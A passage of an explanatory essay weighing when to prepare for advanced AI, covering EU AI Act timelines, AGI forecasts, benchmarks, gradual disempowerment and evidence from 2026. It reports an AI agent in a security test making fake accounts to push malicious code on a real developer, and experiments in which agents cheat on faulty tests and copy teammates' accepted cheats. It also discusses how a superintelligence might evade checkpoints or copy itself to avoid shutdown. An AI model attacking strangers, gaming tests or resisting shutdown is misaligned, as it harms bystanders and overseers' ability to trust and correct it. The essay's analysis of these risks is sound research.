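| Act enters into force | August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
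| First bans apply | February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
| Duties on makers of general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| Rules apply to high-risk uses such as sorting job applications and credit scoring | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| Rules apply to high-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

The last two dates are later than in the original Act because legislators postponed them in 2026. One reason was a shortage of technical standards, which tell companies in detail how to comply. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 from Europe's standards bodies, which missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. A law passed on time can therefore still take years to provide a working safeguard.

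Parts of the same law took much less time. Duties on the makers of general-purpose models applied less than three years after ChatGPT appeared, although the Commission couldn't fine anyone for breaches in the first year. The 2026 amendment also banned AI systems that generate child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists as the ninth prohibited practice. The ban took effect in December 2026, about a year after the Commission proposed the amendment. This is good evidence that governments can act quickly once a harm is obvious, but in both cases legislators were adding to a law begun in 2021.

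It is also easier to judge when to start work on a law than on a scientific problem, because legislators know roughly how long a law takes to pass. Nobody knows how long it would take to find a way to keep a superintelligence under control, since nobody has done it, and Evan Hubinger said in September 2026 that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan.

### When the danger might arrive

Forecasts differ by decades. The largest recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), collected answers in April and May of that year. It asked about artificial general intelligence, meaning a commercially available system that can outperform a strong professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that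 such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050.

Much shorter estimates come from *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026). Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, disagreed about how likely a "software-only singularity" is, in which AI improves itself using roughly the computers and data that companies already have. Erdil thought the evidence too weak to give this more than a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. In another interview that month, *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports an even more alarming estimate from one of the backers of Jacob Coxon's warning.

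| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, if nobody slows development | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Superforecasters | Artificial general intelligence, if it comes before 2100 | Median 2047 |
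| Experts on the same panel | Artificial general intelligence, if it comes before 2100 | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |

These people are forecasting different things, which accounts for some of the spread. The panel's definition requires a product on sale at a reasonable price and a majority of experts who agree about it. A company could have a dangerous system in its own data centre years before that. A system could also meet the definition and be harmless.

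Even the slowest forecast in the table leaves less time than it seems to. The expert figures combine to give roughly a 20% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2039 (80% of 25%). A law that took as long as the AI Act's rules on products would have to be started by about 2032 to be in force before 2039. Somebody who trusts the panel could therefore reasonably put off a new law for a few years, but not for twenty. On the estimate of Erdil, the cautious one in that debate, such a law has a 10–20% chance of already being too late.

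Erdil and Kokotajlo didn't think the gap between 20% and 50% mattered much for what to do. By Patel's account, they agreed that either figure meant society needed a sensible plan. They disagreed about whether it should include a pause in AI development, which Erdil thought was premature.

### Whether a warning would come

Someone who prefers to wait might rely on tests of what AI systems can do, but these may give little warning. One such test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a model into interactive environments with no stated rules or goal, so the model has to explore, remember and plan (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). When the ARC Prize foundation launched it in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%. By 3 September, OpenAI's new model had reached 62.7% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on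 that setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

Anyone who decided in March to start preparing once a model passed 50% would have seen one do so within about six months. Every law in the table above had a far longer lead time.

A high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous, because the test doesn't measure whether a model could make a weapon or would resist its operators. Gary Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the September result impressive but denied that it proved general intelligence, and he expected the model to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. The score also depends heavily on the harness, the software that controls what the model can record and carry forward between moves. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that the September model got 62.7% with ARC Prize's harness and 99.9%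 with OpenAI's. Designers of such tests also look for tasks that current models can't do, so the first scores are bound to be low and a steep rise is less surprising than it looks.

But these objections don't help the case for waiting, because they make benchmarks less reliable as alarms. If a system can score 100% without being dangerous, we also can't assume that one scoring 1% is safe.

Forecasts could also serve as a warning, but they have moved both later and earlier. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) records that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026. In August Kokotajlo, the team member with the earliest forecast, gave an even chance that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would arrive before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports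 that by November the whole team thought it would probably arrive in 2027. Patel says he also revised his view over three months. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) he expects it by 2030.

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, AI experts somewhat less, and only company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. For example, experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey predicted how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, an AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median expert said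 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before it closed three weeks later, the evaluation organisation METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Future errors may not be in the same direction, but this record makes it risky to rely on forecasters to warn us in time.

People also have to recognise a warning when it comes. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this as a sign that an intelligence explosion was months away. Others will conclude that the company's engineers have better tools. If this was the warning, it hasn't produced agreement, and a government that had promised to act on a clear signal could honestly say it hadn't yet seen one.

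### The case for waiting

None of this proves that early work does any good. People who prepare for a technology that doesn't exist have to guess what it will be like, and may guess wrong. In 2019 Russell was worried mainly about machines that pursue a fixed objective that humans have written down. The most capable systems since then have been language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text before developers train them to behave acceptably. Some of his concerns carry over, but a researcher who spent 2019 looking for a safe way to write down the objective probably wasted some of that time.

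Researchers who start later will know more, have better tools, and be able to experiment on the real system or something close to it. The extreme version of this case for waiting is that AI should do the research. In Patel's interview, Christiano says that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and that the hope is for AI systems to find the solution during the intelligence explosion. If they can, a year of human effort now might achieve only as much as an afternoon of machine effort later. Money not spent on speculative work can also help people whom AI is harming today.

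The most developed case for patience is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from its use, which spreads slowly wherever mistakes are costly. They had studied about fifty ways institutions predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. A newer tool that hospitals tried for detecting sepsis missed two thirds of cases. Driverless cars took more than twenty years to develop because it wasn't safe to let them learn from crashes. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

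If they are right, the world will have time to notice problems and correct them. They compare today's forecasters to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about life with factories but not about electricity or computers. So they see no need to plan beyond the period their essay describes, in which AI is already much more advanced than it is now.

They advise governments to build resilience now, which means getting better at coping with whatever happens. Their examples include ways to audit and monitor AI systems, and defences at the points attackers target, such as email filters that catch fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them. Most of this work would still be useful if a guess about the future turned out to be wrong.

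### The reply from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, which expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, argued in reply that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, when the boldest ones determine the pace of adoption. Hospitals may be slow to buy a sepsis detector, but one study found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. Another found that the share of lawyers using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In July 2025 Elon Musk's social network X updated its chatbot, Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler". The company put it back into service after a short break.

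The figure for doctors is weaker evidence than it seems, because a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still makes the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about systems that make decisions or strongly shape them.

The writers have a better point about who needs to adopt AI for their scenario to happen, namely the AI companies, the government and the armed forces. A company that uses its own models to speed up its research doesn't need permission from a hospital regulator or a sceptical medical director. METR's later estimate for Anthropic suggests this is already happening. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their essay, so their evidence doesn't cover the armed forces either.

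They also reject the idea that governments can set a risk aside because it is speculative. They recall that in March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated from its rapid spread and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" thought very bad outcomes were rare and the forecast depended on too many unproven assumptions. By the time those assumptions proved correct, it was too late for many precautions.

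The writers would take some basic steps now even if superintelligence were fifty or a hundred years away. They list problems that people wish earlier generations had tackled, including climate change, antibiotic resistance and a shortage of houses. The list is persuasive but one-sided, because people forget the preparations they didn't need. The writers know this, and mention the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet as a false alarm. But antibiotic resistance is a good example for them, because cautious prescribing would have been a small burden and biologists had described the danger long before it became serious.

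Narayanan and Kapoor, like the AI Futures Project, want companies to be open about their models, whistleblowers to have protection, developers to report incidents and countries to cooperate. They disagree about limiting who can have powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think such limits make society more fragile by concentrating power in a few companies, while the AI Futures Project thinks widely available AI would be harder for governments to control in an emergency. Neither side advises governments to put off preparing, although only the AI Futures Project wants preparation aimed specifically at superintelligence.

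### Knowledge and control

People who argue for waiting point out that more will be known later, but they tend to overlook that AI may also be harder to change by then. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses, habits and laws have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a city could easily have limited cars in 1910, when hardly anyone foresaw the congestion and smog, but by 1960 people had built whole suburbs where residents needed a car.

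Collingridge advised people to choose technologies they could correct later and to limit the harm from mistakes, rather than try harder to predict the future. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by resilience. It works for cars, because a badly planned city can still build a tram line. It works less well for a system that might resist correction, and a superintelligence could be impossible to change by the stage when other technologies are only difficult to change.

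The dilemma leaves open how far ahead anyone can usefully think. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Seth Lazar proposes a limit he calls the technological horizon. The horizon encloses the possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from what they know about AI and society today. AI agents that do office work are inside it, because they extend existing systems and would enter an economy that economists can already describe. Life under unlimited scientific progress is outside it, and predicting that life would be like predicting what happens after someone asks a genie for infinite wishes.

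Lazar thinks ethical work on anything beyond the horizon is generally a bad strategy, because it rarely recommends a specific action and better evidence will make most of it redundant. He counts AI that transforms every part of society as within the horizon if it will resemble the systems people work with now and arrive in a world that is otherwise much the same. He thinks it meets both conditions, because he sees a real chance of such AI within ten years. He would therefore like researchers to draft something like standard operating procedures, which governments could adapt at short notice.

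His test implies that people should do most of their detailed preparation for the case in which transformative AI comes soon, even if they think it will probably come late. If it is five years away, early work is urgent, and it is feasible because the systems will probably be descendants of current ones. If it is sixty years away, early work is less urgent and likely to be wrong.

### Spending effort on a risk of unknown date

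The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord had reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He noted that people see a danger more clearly as it gets closer, which favours leaving detailed work until later. But some work is more valuable the earlier it happens. A small push can change a field's direction while it is young, and people who learn relevant skills or recruit others increase how much can be done afterwards. So work on controlling one specific kind of model may be best left until the model exists, but training the researchers who will do that work has to start years earlier.

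In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt added that more people will work on a risk as it approaches. If AI arrives late, many researchers will have had time to study it, and an extra researcher today will make little difference. If it arrives early, only the people already working on it will have contributed.

A rough calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose each doubling of total effort brings the same benefit, so that the value of one more year of a researcher's work is proportional to 1 divided by the total. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance the danger comes early, after 1,000 researcher-years of work, and a 60% chance it comes late, after 60,000. In arbitrary units, a year of work aimed at the early case is then worth 0.10 ÷ 1,000, or 0.0001, and a year aimed at the late case is worth 0.60 ÷ 60,000, or 0.00001. Work on the early case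 is worth ten times as much, even though that case is a sixth as likely.

The numbers are invented, and the result depends on the assumption about diminishing returns. If the first thousand years of work achieve almost nothing because the problem needs a much larger effort, the advantage of the early case could disappear. But people can accept the argument without believing that superintelligence is probably near. Someone who agrees with the median expert about 2050 could still think that most of today's effort should go into preparing for the unlikely early dates.

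### Later chances to intervene

People may not need an early warning if they will have plenty of opportunities to stop later. Steven Pinker puts this argument briefly: "don't build one". Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made a longer version of it in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* in 2023. They identify three ways one species has driven another to extinction: competing with it for resources, hunting or over-consuming it, and changing its environment. They argue that none of these applies to current AI. People supply AI with its energy, chips and data centres, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep them alive until machines could do everything from mining metals to building power stations. To kill on a large scale, it would also need control of weapons of mass destruction. Every step towards such a world would be a "natural checkpoint" at which humans could intervene.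 They conclude that people will know in advance when the danger is becoming credible.

Richards and colleagues don't want research on existential risk to stop, but they object to making it a global priority. They point out that humanity spends relatively little on deflecting asteroids, although asteroids have caused extinctions before. This answers Russell's asteroid neatly, but it overlooks why modest spending on asteroids is reasonable. Astronomers have already found nearly all the nearby asteroids big enough to threaten civilisation, and in 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid to test whether the collision would change the asteroid's orbit. People paid for both the search and the test without having a date for an impact.

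Swoboda and colleagues accept that humans will face important choices but doubt that the later choices offer much protection. A superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, and use undiscovered software flaws to reach weapons nobody had given it. If it had infiltrated power grids and banks, switching it off might do serious damage, and it could have copied itself elsewhere.

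This reply perhaps underestimates the obstacles a superintelligence would face. Hacking a bank would not give an AI a chip factory, and Richards and colleagues are right that robots have developed much more slowly than software. However, companies have ordinary commercial reasons to automate mines and factories, so each checkpoint along the way might look like a sensible investment, with no obvious moment to object. An AI's dependence on people also wouldn't give it a reason to leave them in charge.

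Swoboda and colleagues think the choice whether to build a superintelligence at all is more promising. But this works only if people recognise that they are about to build something dangerous, and everyone capable of building it then agrees not to. The danger is hard to recognise because models have acquired abilities their developers didn't predict, and methods for looking inside them can produce plausible but wrong explanations. Agreement is no easier to reach, since no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2023, even though profits from generative AI were still limited.

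Some checkpoints will exist only if people build them in advance. Christiano wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion, and the American companies would be unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. The AI company employees who wrote to the US government in July 2026 wanted it to build another such checkpoint.

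## What needs attention before any singularity?

### The years in between

Commentators who divide AI's dangers into today's harms and extinction leave out everything in between, much as researchers used to. Parson, Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context*, found that studies of AI's effects on society fell into two clusters. One dealt with problems such as bias, privacy and due process in systems already in use or soon to be, and the other dealt with superintelligence. Far fewer people studied the period in between, when AI might transform how people live while staying mostly under human control. Parson and colleagues thought this period could matter most, because large disruptions were fairly likely and people could still do something about them.

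Parson and colleagues argued that the gap exists because the middle is hard to study. Researchers can study a lending program by examining its past decisions, and they can study superintelligence by assuming a machine with certain abilities and reasoning about what it would do, taking for granted that laws and politics would hardly matter. Neither method works for the middle, because it has no records yet and people will still make the important decisions. The outcome therefore depends on how companies and governments react to one another, so Parson and colleagues proposed studying what these decision-makers want, what they know and how each responds to the others.

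A year later, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute asked in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020) whether both camps had reason to care about this period. He defines near-term AI as systems that exist or that developers clearly know how to build, and long-term AI as systems with at least human-level general intelligence. The medium term lies between them. His "medium-term AI hypothesis" is that at some point during this period, AI raises issues that matter to both camps. People who care about present harms should be interested because injustice and armed conflict will still exist, and those who care about superintelligence because developers will design the first human-level systems during those years.

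The hypothesis could be false. Baum says the medium term could be a "dead zone", too uncertain to interest one camp and too unimportant to interest the other. This is more likely if the medium term is long, because today's techniques and problems would have little to do with those of its final years. If human-level AI were 500 years away, hardly anyone working on present harms would take an interest. Forecasts now put human-level AI much sooner, so a dead zone looks less likely than in 2020, but people also have less time to use the medium term well.

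Baum looked for support in four areas:

| Area | Support in 2020 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Governance institutions | Strong | Bodies that governments set up now may last until human-level AI arrives |
| Cooperation among developers | Ambiguous | Regulation may play only a small part, private ownership is hard to apply to software, and voluntary cooperation was still young |
| Corporate development | Open question | It depends on whether research towards human-level AI makes money along the way |
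| Militaries and national security | Some | Armed forces plan decades ahead and already follow research on advanced AI |

Companies have since largely answered the open question. OpenAI and Anthropic sell each model while they build a more capable one, so today's customers help to pay for the systems that Jacob Coxon warned about. This supports Baum's hypothesis, because the products that cause harm now also finance future risks. Voluntary cooperation has been less successful. Baum was somewhat encouraged when the Chinese company Baidu joined the Partnership on AI, an ethics group founded by American technology firms, but Baidu left within weeks of his article's publication.

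### Choices that are hard to undo

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called the division between the two camps a mistake and argued for more attention to the connections between near-term and long-term concerns. One such connection is path dependence, in which an early choice limits later ones, as in the Collingridge dilemma.

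Baum's examples come from outside AI. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council still reflect the outcome of the Second World War because countries cannot agree on a different list. In 2016, some American nuclear systems still used 8-inch floppy disks from the 1970s. The US Air Force plans to fly B-52 bombers built in the 1960s into the 2050s. A targeting program installed in one today could still be choosing targets thirty years from now, and it would still count as near-term AI under Baum's definition.

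*Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’*, an essay from the University of Cambridge, applies the idea to inequality. Biased algorithms, technological unemployment and the growing power of technology companies could together lock in much more extreme inequality than exists now. The essay recommends looking 5 to 15 years ahead, because current trends are still some guide to that period and the problems aren't yet entrenched. But the shorter forecasts put human-level AI well within 15 years, so the near end of that range is now more useful.

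Early choices are not always permanent. Britain's AI Safety Institute survived, but the government dropped bias from its priorities, which weakens Baum's strongest case a little. Anyone who wants an institution to protect people in ten years has to defend its remit as well as keep it open.

### From many small harms to a collapse

Path dependence explains how a present harm could last. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that present harms could also add up to an existential catastrophe. She distinguishes this accumulative route from a decisive one, in which a single abrupt event causes the catastrophe, as with Bostrom's paperclip machine. On the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to recover, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which emissions that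 each seem trivial add up to a significant total.

She illustrates the accumulative route with a story set in 2040, which goes roughly like this:

1. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda become so common that people can no longer hold a rational public debate.
2. Criminals take over badly protected household devices and use them to attack power grids and communications. Small laboratories use AI to design more dangerous pathogens.
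3. Governments, including democratic ones, watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves and stop trusting institutions.
4. Automation eliminates nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones replace them. A handful of companies control the most capable AI.
5. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power across three continents. Markets crash, and riots follow.
6. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order. Errors spread through the AI systems that run hospitals and communications.
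7. Governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilisation may never recover.

The early steps are easy to believe because milder versions of most of them have already happened, but the last is much harder to believe. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 grew from a local crisis into a global one. But most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years, partly because the same connections that spread the virus also carried vaccines. Her reply explains how a collapse might spread, but not why it would be permanent.

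A more modest claim, that small harms make a large shock more dangerous, is easier to defend. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of a disaster as bad as the blackout in the story. If a healthy society has a 1 in 1,000 chance of never recovering from one, the annual risk of permanent collapse is 1 in 20,000. If distrust and unemployment raise the chance of not recovering to 1 in 20, the annual risk rises to 1 in 400, which is fifty times higher even though disasters are no more frequent. The numbers are invented, but this is why someone who cares only about existential risk might want to protect local newspapers.

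Kasirzadeh also answers the complaint that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for stress across the banking system. The proposal is sensible, but expectations for it should be modest, because regulators failed to foresee the 2008 crisis despite having far better data on banks than anyone has on public trust.

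### Losing influence without a collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over economies, governments and cultures without any of these systems breaking down. It argues that the systems serve people fairly well mainly because they depend on people. Citizens influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying to, because the systems can't work without their labour. If AI replaced that labour, people would lose the influence it gives them and much of what makes their deliberate influence effective.

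Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers, so companies mostly make things that wage earners want. If AI did nearly all the work, wages would shrink and companies would have less reason to make what former workers wanted.

Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. States that live on oil revenue can more easily ignore their citizens, and a state that lived on taxes from AI companies might be able to do the same. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, which limits what a ruler can order, but an automated army might not refuse. An ideology that destroyed its followers used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

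All of this could happen even if each AI system did what its owner asked. People might even grow richer for a while as their share of influence fell, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, and people would struggle to feed themselves in a booming economy.

Even if people noticed this and tried to stop it, Kulveit and colleagues argue, remedies in one area can create weakness in another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, which would protect living standards but leave citizens dependent on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies that profited from replacing workers could also spend those profits on lobbying. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing this.

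*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people's loss of influence as existential only if they also have no realistic means of getting it back. Depending on AI or handing decisions to it for a time isn't enough. Most people already depend on power stations they couldn't run, but they can still vote for a government that will regulate those stations.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI agents, answers fears of disempowerment by arguing that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Norway offers some support for this, because it was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Good institutions can therefore survive a government's sudden wealth. But Norway still taxes its citizens and needs their work, so it doesn't show what would happen if a government needed neither.

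*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) is less optimistic that law would help. It considers a proposal to give AI systems rights to own property and make contracts, so that both sides gain from keeping the peace. It argues that this works only while an AI gains more from trading with humans than from breaking the agreement, and that the gains from trade fall to zero as the AI stops needing people. The paper accepts that economic growth would make people cheap to support, but an AI that could outbid them for land and energy might still leave them with less. Its argument treats AI as a party with interests of its own, an assumption Kulveit and colleagues don't need.

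In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička complains more generally that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards disaster with no meaningful opposition, where feedback loops only make matters worse. In practice people strike, campaign, pass laws and change their minds, and a technology that makes something possible doesn't force anyone to do it. Jedlička thinks the expectation of superintelligence alone could cause upheaval before any such system existed. The alarm that followed Coxon's posts was a small example.

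This criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance at length and explain why they expect it to fail, and Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries along the way. But Jedlička is right that a general tendency doesn't show that resistance would fail permanently in every country, as it would have to for the scenarios to end in an existential catastrophe.

The route Kasirzadeh describes is both a near-term harm and a long-run risk, since it starts with fraud and surveillance by systems already in use and ends with the loss of humanity's future. The route Kulveit and colleagues describe is mostly a long-run risk, because it requires AI that outperforms people in almost every role, even if that AI arrives gradually. Kasirzadeh says that only some social harms have existential implications, so it would be a mistake to treat every harm as a step towards extinction.

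### Evidence from 2026

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks, and had given them access to the open internet and switched off some of their safety filters. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers. AISI's *Incident Report* says agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Anthropic model used fake accounts to press the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. In October AISI published a second report on why the model had done this.

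AISI said no harm resulted. If the maintainer had accepted the code, the victims could have included anyone who installed the software, most of whom would never have heard of the test. The unusual conditions make the incident a poor guide to how often such things happen in ordinary use, but they don't explain why an agent would choose to attack a stranger.

Safety researchers have warned for decades that a machine might do something like this, taking harmful steps that nobody asked for in pursuit of a goal, though they usually imagined a much more capable machine. Researchers on present harms had predicted this kind of damage, but not from this cause. Kasirzadeh's survey of social risks lists cyberattacks and automated manipulation under malicious use, but nobody at AISI wanted this attack. Timnit Gebru's question about the collapsed bridge still applies, because people chose to leave the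 internet connection open. A full investigation would have to examine both that decision and the model.

Companies increasingly have many AI agents work together on software. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid 2026) reports 17 experiments on whether bad behaviour spreads among such agents. The behaviour studied was reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave a total of 20,111 agents programming problems that included a faulty test. An agent could pass the test only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

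When agents built on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put them in teams that shared a record of everyone's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Marking cheats as rejected did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats then cheated themselves.

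Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheat in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced the share of cheats after three further rounds from 30% to 12%.

These results have important limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem. The cheating didn't always last, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem. Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test all 84 times, although another team had found an earlier Claude model more prone to copying than an OpenAI model.

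These experiments hurt nobody, but in a real company, customers who relied on software that passed its tests without working properly would be at risk. Safety researchers have worried about reward hacking for at least ten years, but mostly as a fault in a single model. Kasirzadeh came closer to predicting its spread when she described errors that grow as one AI system builds on the output of another. A regulator who tests models one at a time, whether for bias or for deception, could miss this kind of failure.

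The third case is jobs. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, attribute the gap more to slower hiring than to layoffs. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

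The study presents AI only as a possible cause. The Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026), a February summary, dates the decline in the main office industries to late 2022. It also attributes the decline to companies that overhired during the pandemic and later streamlined their operations. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so AI can hardly have started the decline, though it may have prolonged it. The 1.5 million figure also assumes that the old trend would have continued.

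*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, gives somewhat better evidence because it identifies which graduates were affected. Among new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries. These falls are consistent with AI doing the work of junior staff, but they could also reflect technology companies that had hired too many programmers and stopped recruiting computing graduates.

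If AI is keeping graduates out of jobs, the people it harms are unusually hard to identify. Graduates who aren't hired can't tell whether AI was the reason, and they have no dismissal to complain or sue about, as a laid-off worker would.

Both camps had predicted job losses, but they disagreed about whether to class them as a near-term or longer-term problem. Most people now count them as a near-term harm. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh listed large-scale job loss among the long-term issues in 2019, and Stephen Hawking and his co-authors had placed economic upheaval in the medium term. Kulveit and colleagues predicted the pattern best. They expected companies to stop investing in people's skills once automation looked likely, even before machines could do the work. A company that hires fewer juniors today will have fewer experienced staff in ten years, which will give it a stronger reason to automate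 senior jobs too.

### What experts worry about up to 2030

A large survey suggests that many experts are most worried about this middle ground. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. They recruited 272 people from 37 countries and held three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts judged how severe each of 24 risks would be, but only in areas they knew. They could also choose up to three of the 24 that most concerned them for the years 2025 to 2030. These came top:

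| Risk | Experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Concentration of power | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality (people no longer agreeing on basic facts) | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or self-copying | 21.6% |

The experts did not agree on a single greatest danger. The most popular choice got only about twice the 12.5% that each risk would have got if everyone had chosen three at random.

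None of the five requires a superintelligence, but each involves more than today's systems continuing unchanged. They come from both traditions. Researchers on present harms have written about disinformation and corporate power for years, while safety researchers have concentrated on weapons and deceptive models. However, the question covered only five years, so an expert who feared superintelligence in 2040 had no reason to mention it.

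The severity estimates need more caution. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took new precautions. With pragmatic precautions, five risks stayed above 10%, including unemployment and inequality. But Saeri and colleagues counted as a catastrophe anything that killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage in other areas, such as to democracy. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage, so a catastrophe by this definition can fall far short of extinction. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than their colleagues, and specialists tend to give higher estimates than superforecasters. The order of the concerns is therefore more informative than the percentages.

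### What a sceptic can consistently ask for

Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible can still want urgent work on most of these problems. AI agents are already writing software together, and companies are hiring fewer graduates. A sceptic can want inspectors to test groups of agents, software projects to be better defended against fake contributors, and governments to find out why office jobs are disappearing. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take roughly this position in *AI as Normal Technology*.

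A sceptic who dismisses a robot takeover as speculation can't consistently warn that deepfakes will end civilisation. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to estimates of extinction applies equally to Kasirzadeh's story of collapse, since there is no record of civilisations worn down by AI. The early steps in her story are different because people can observe them and measure the damage.

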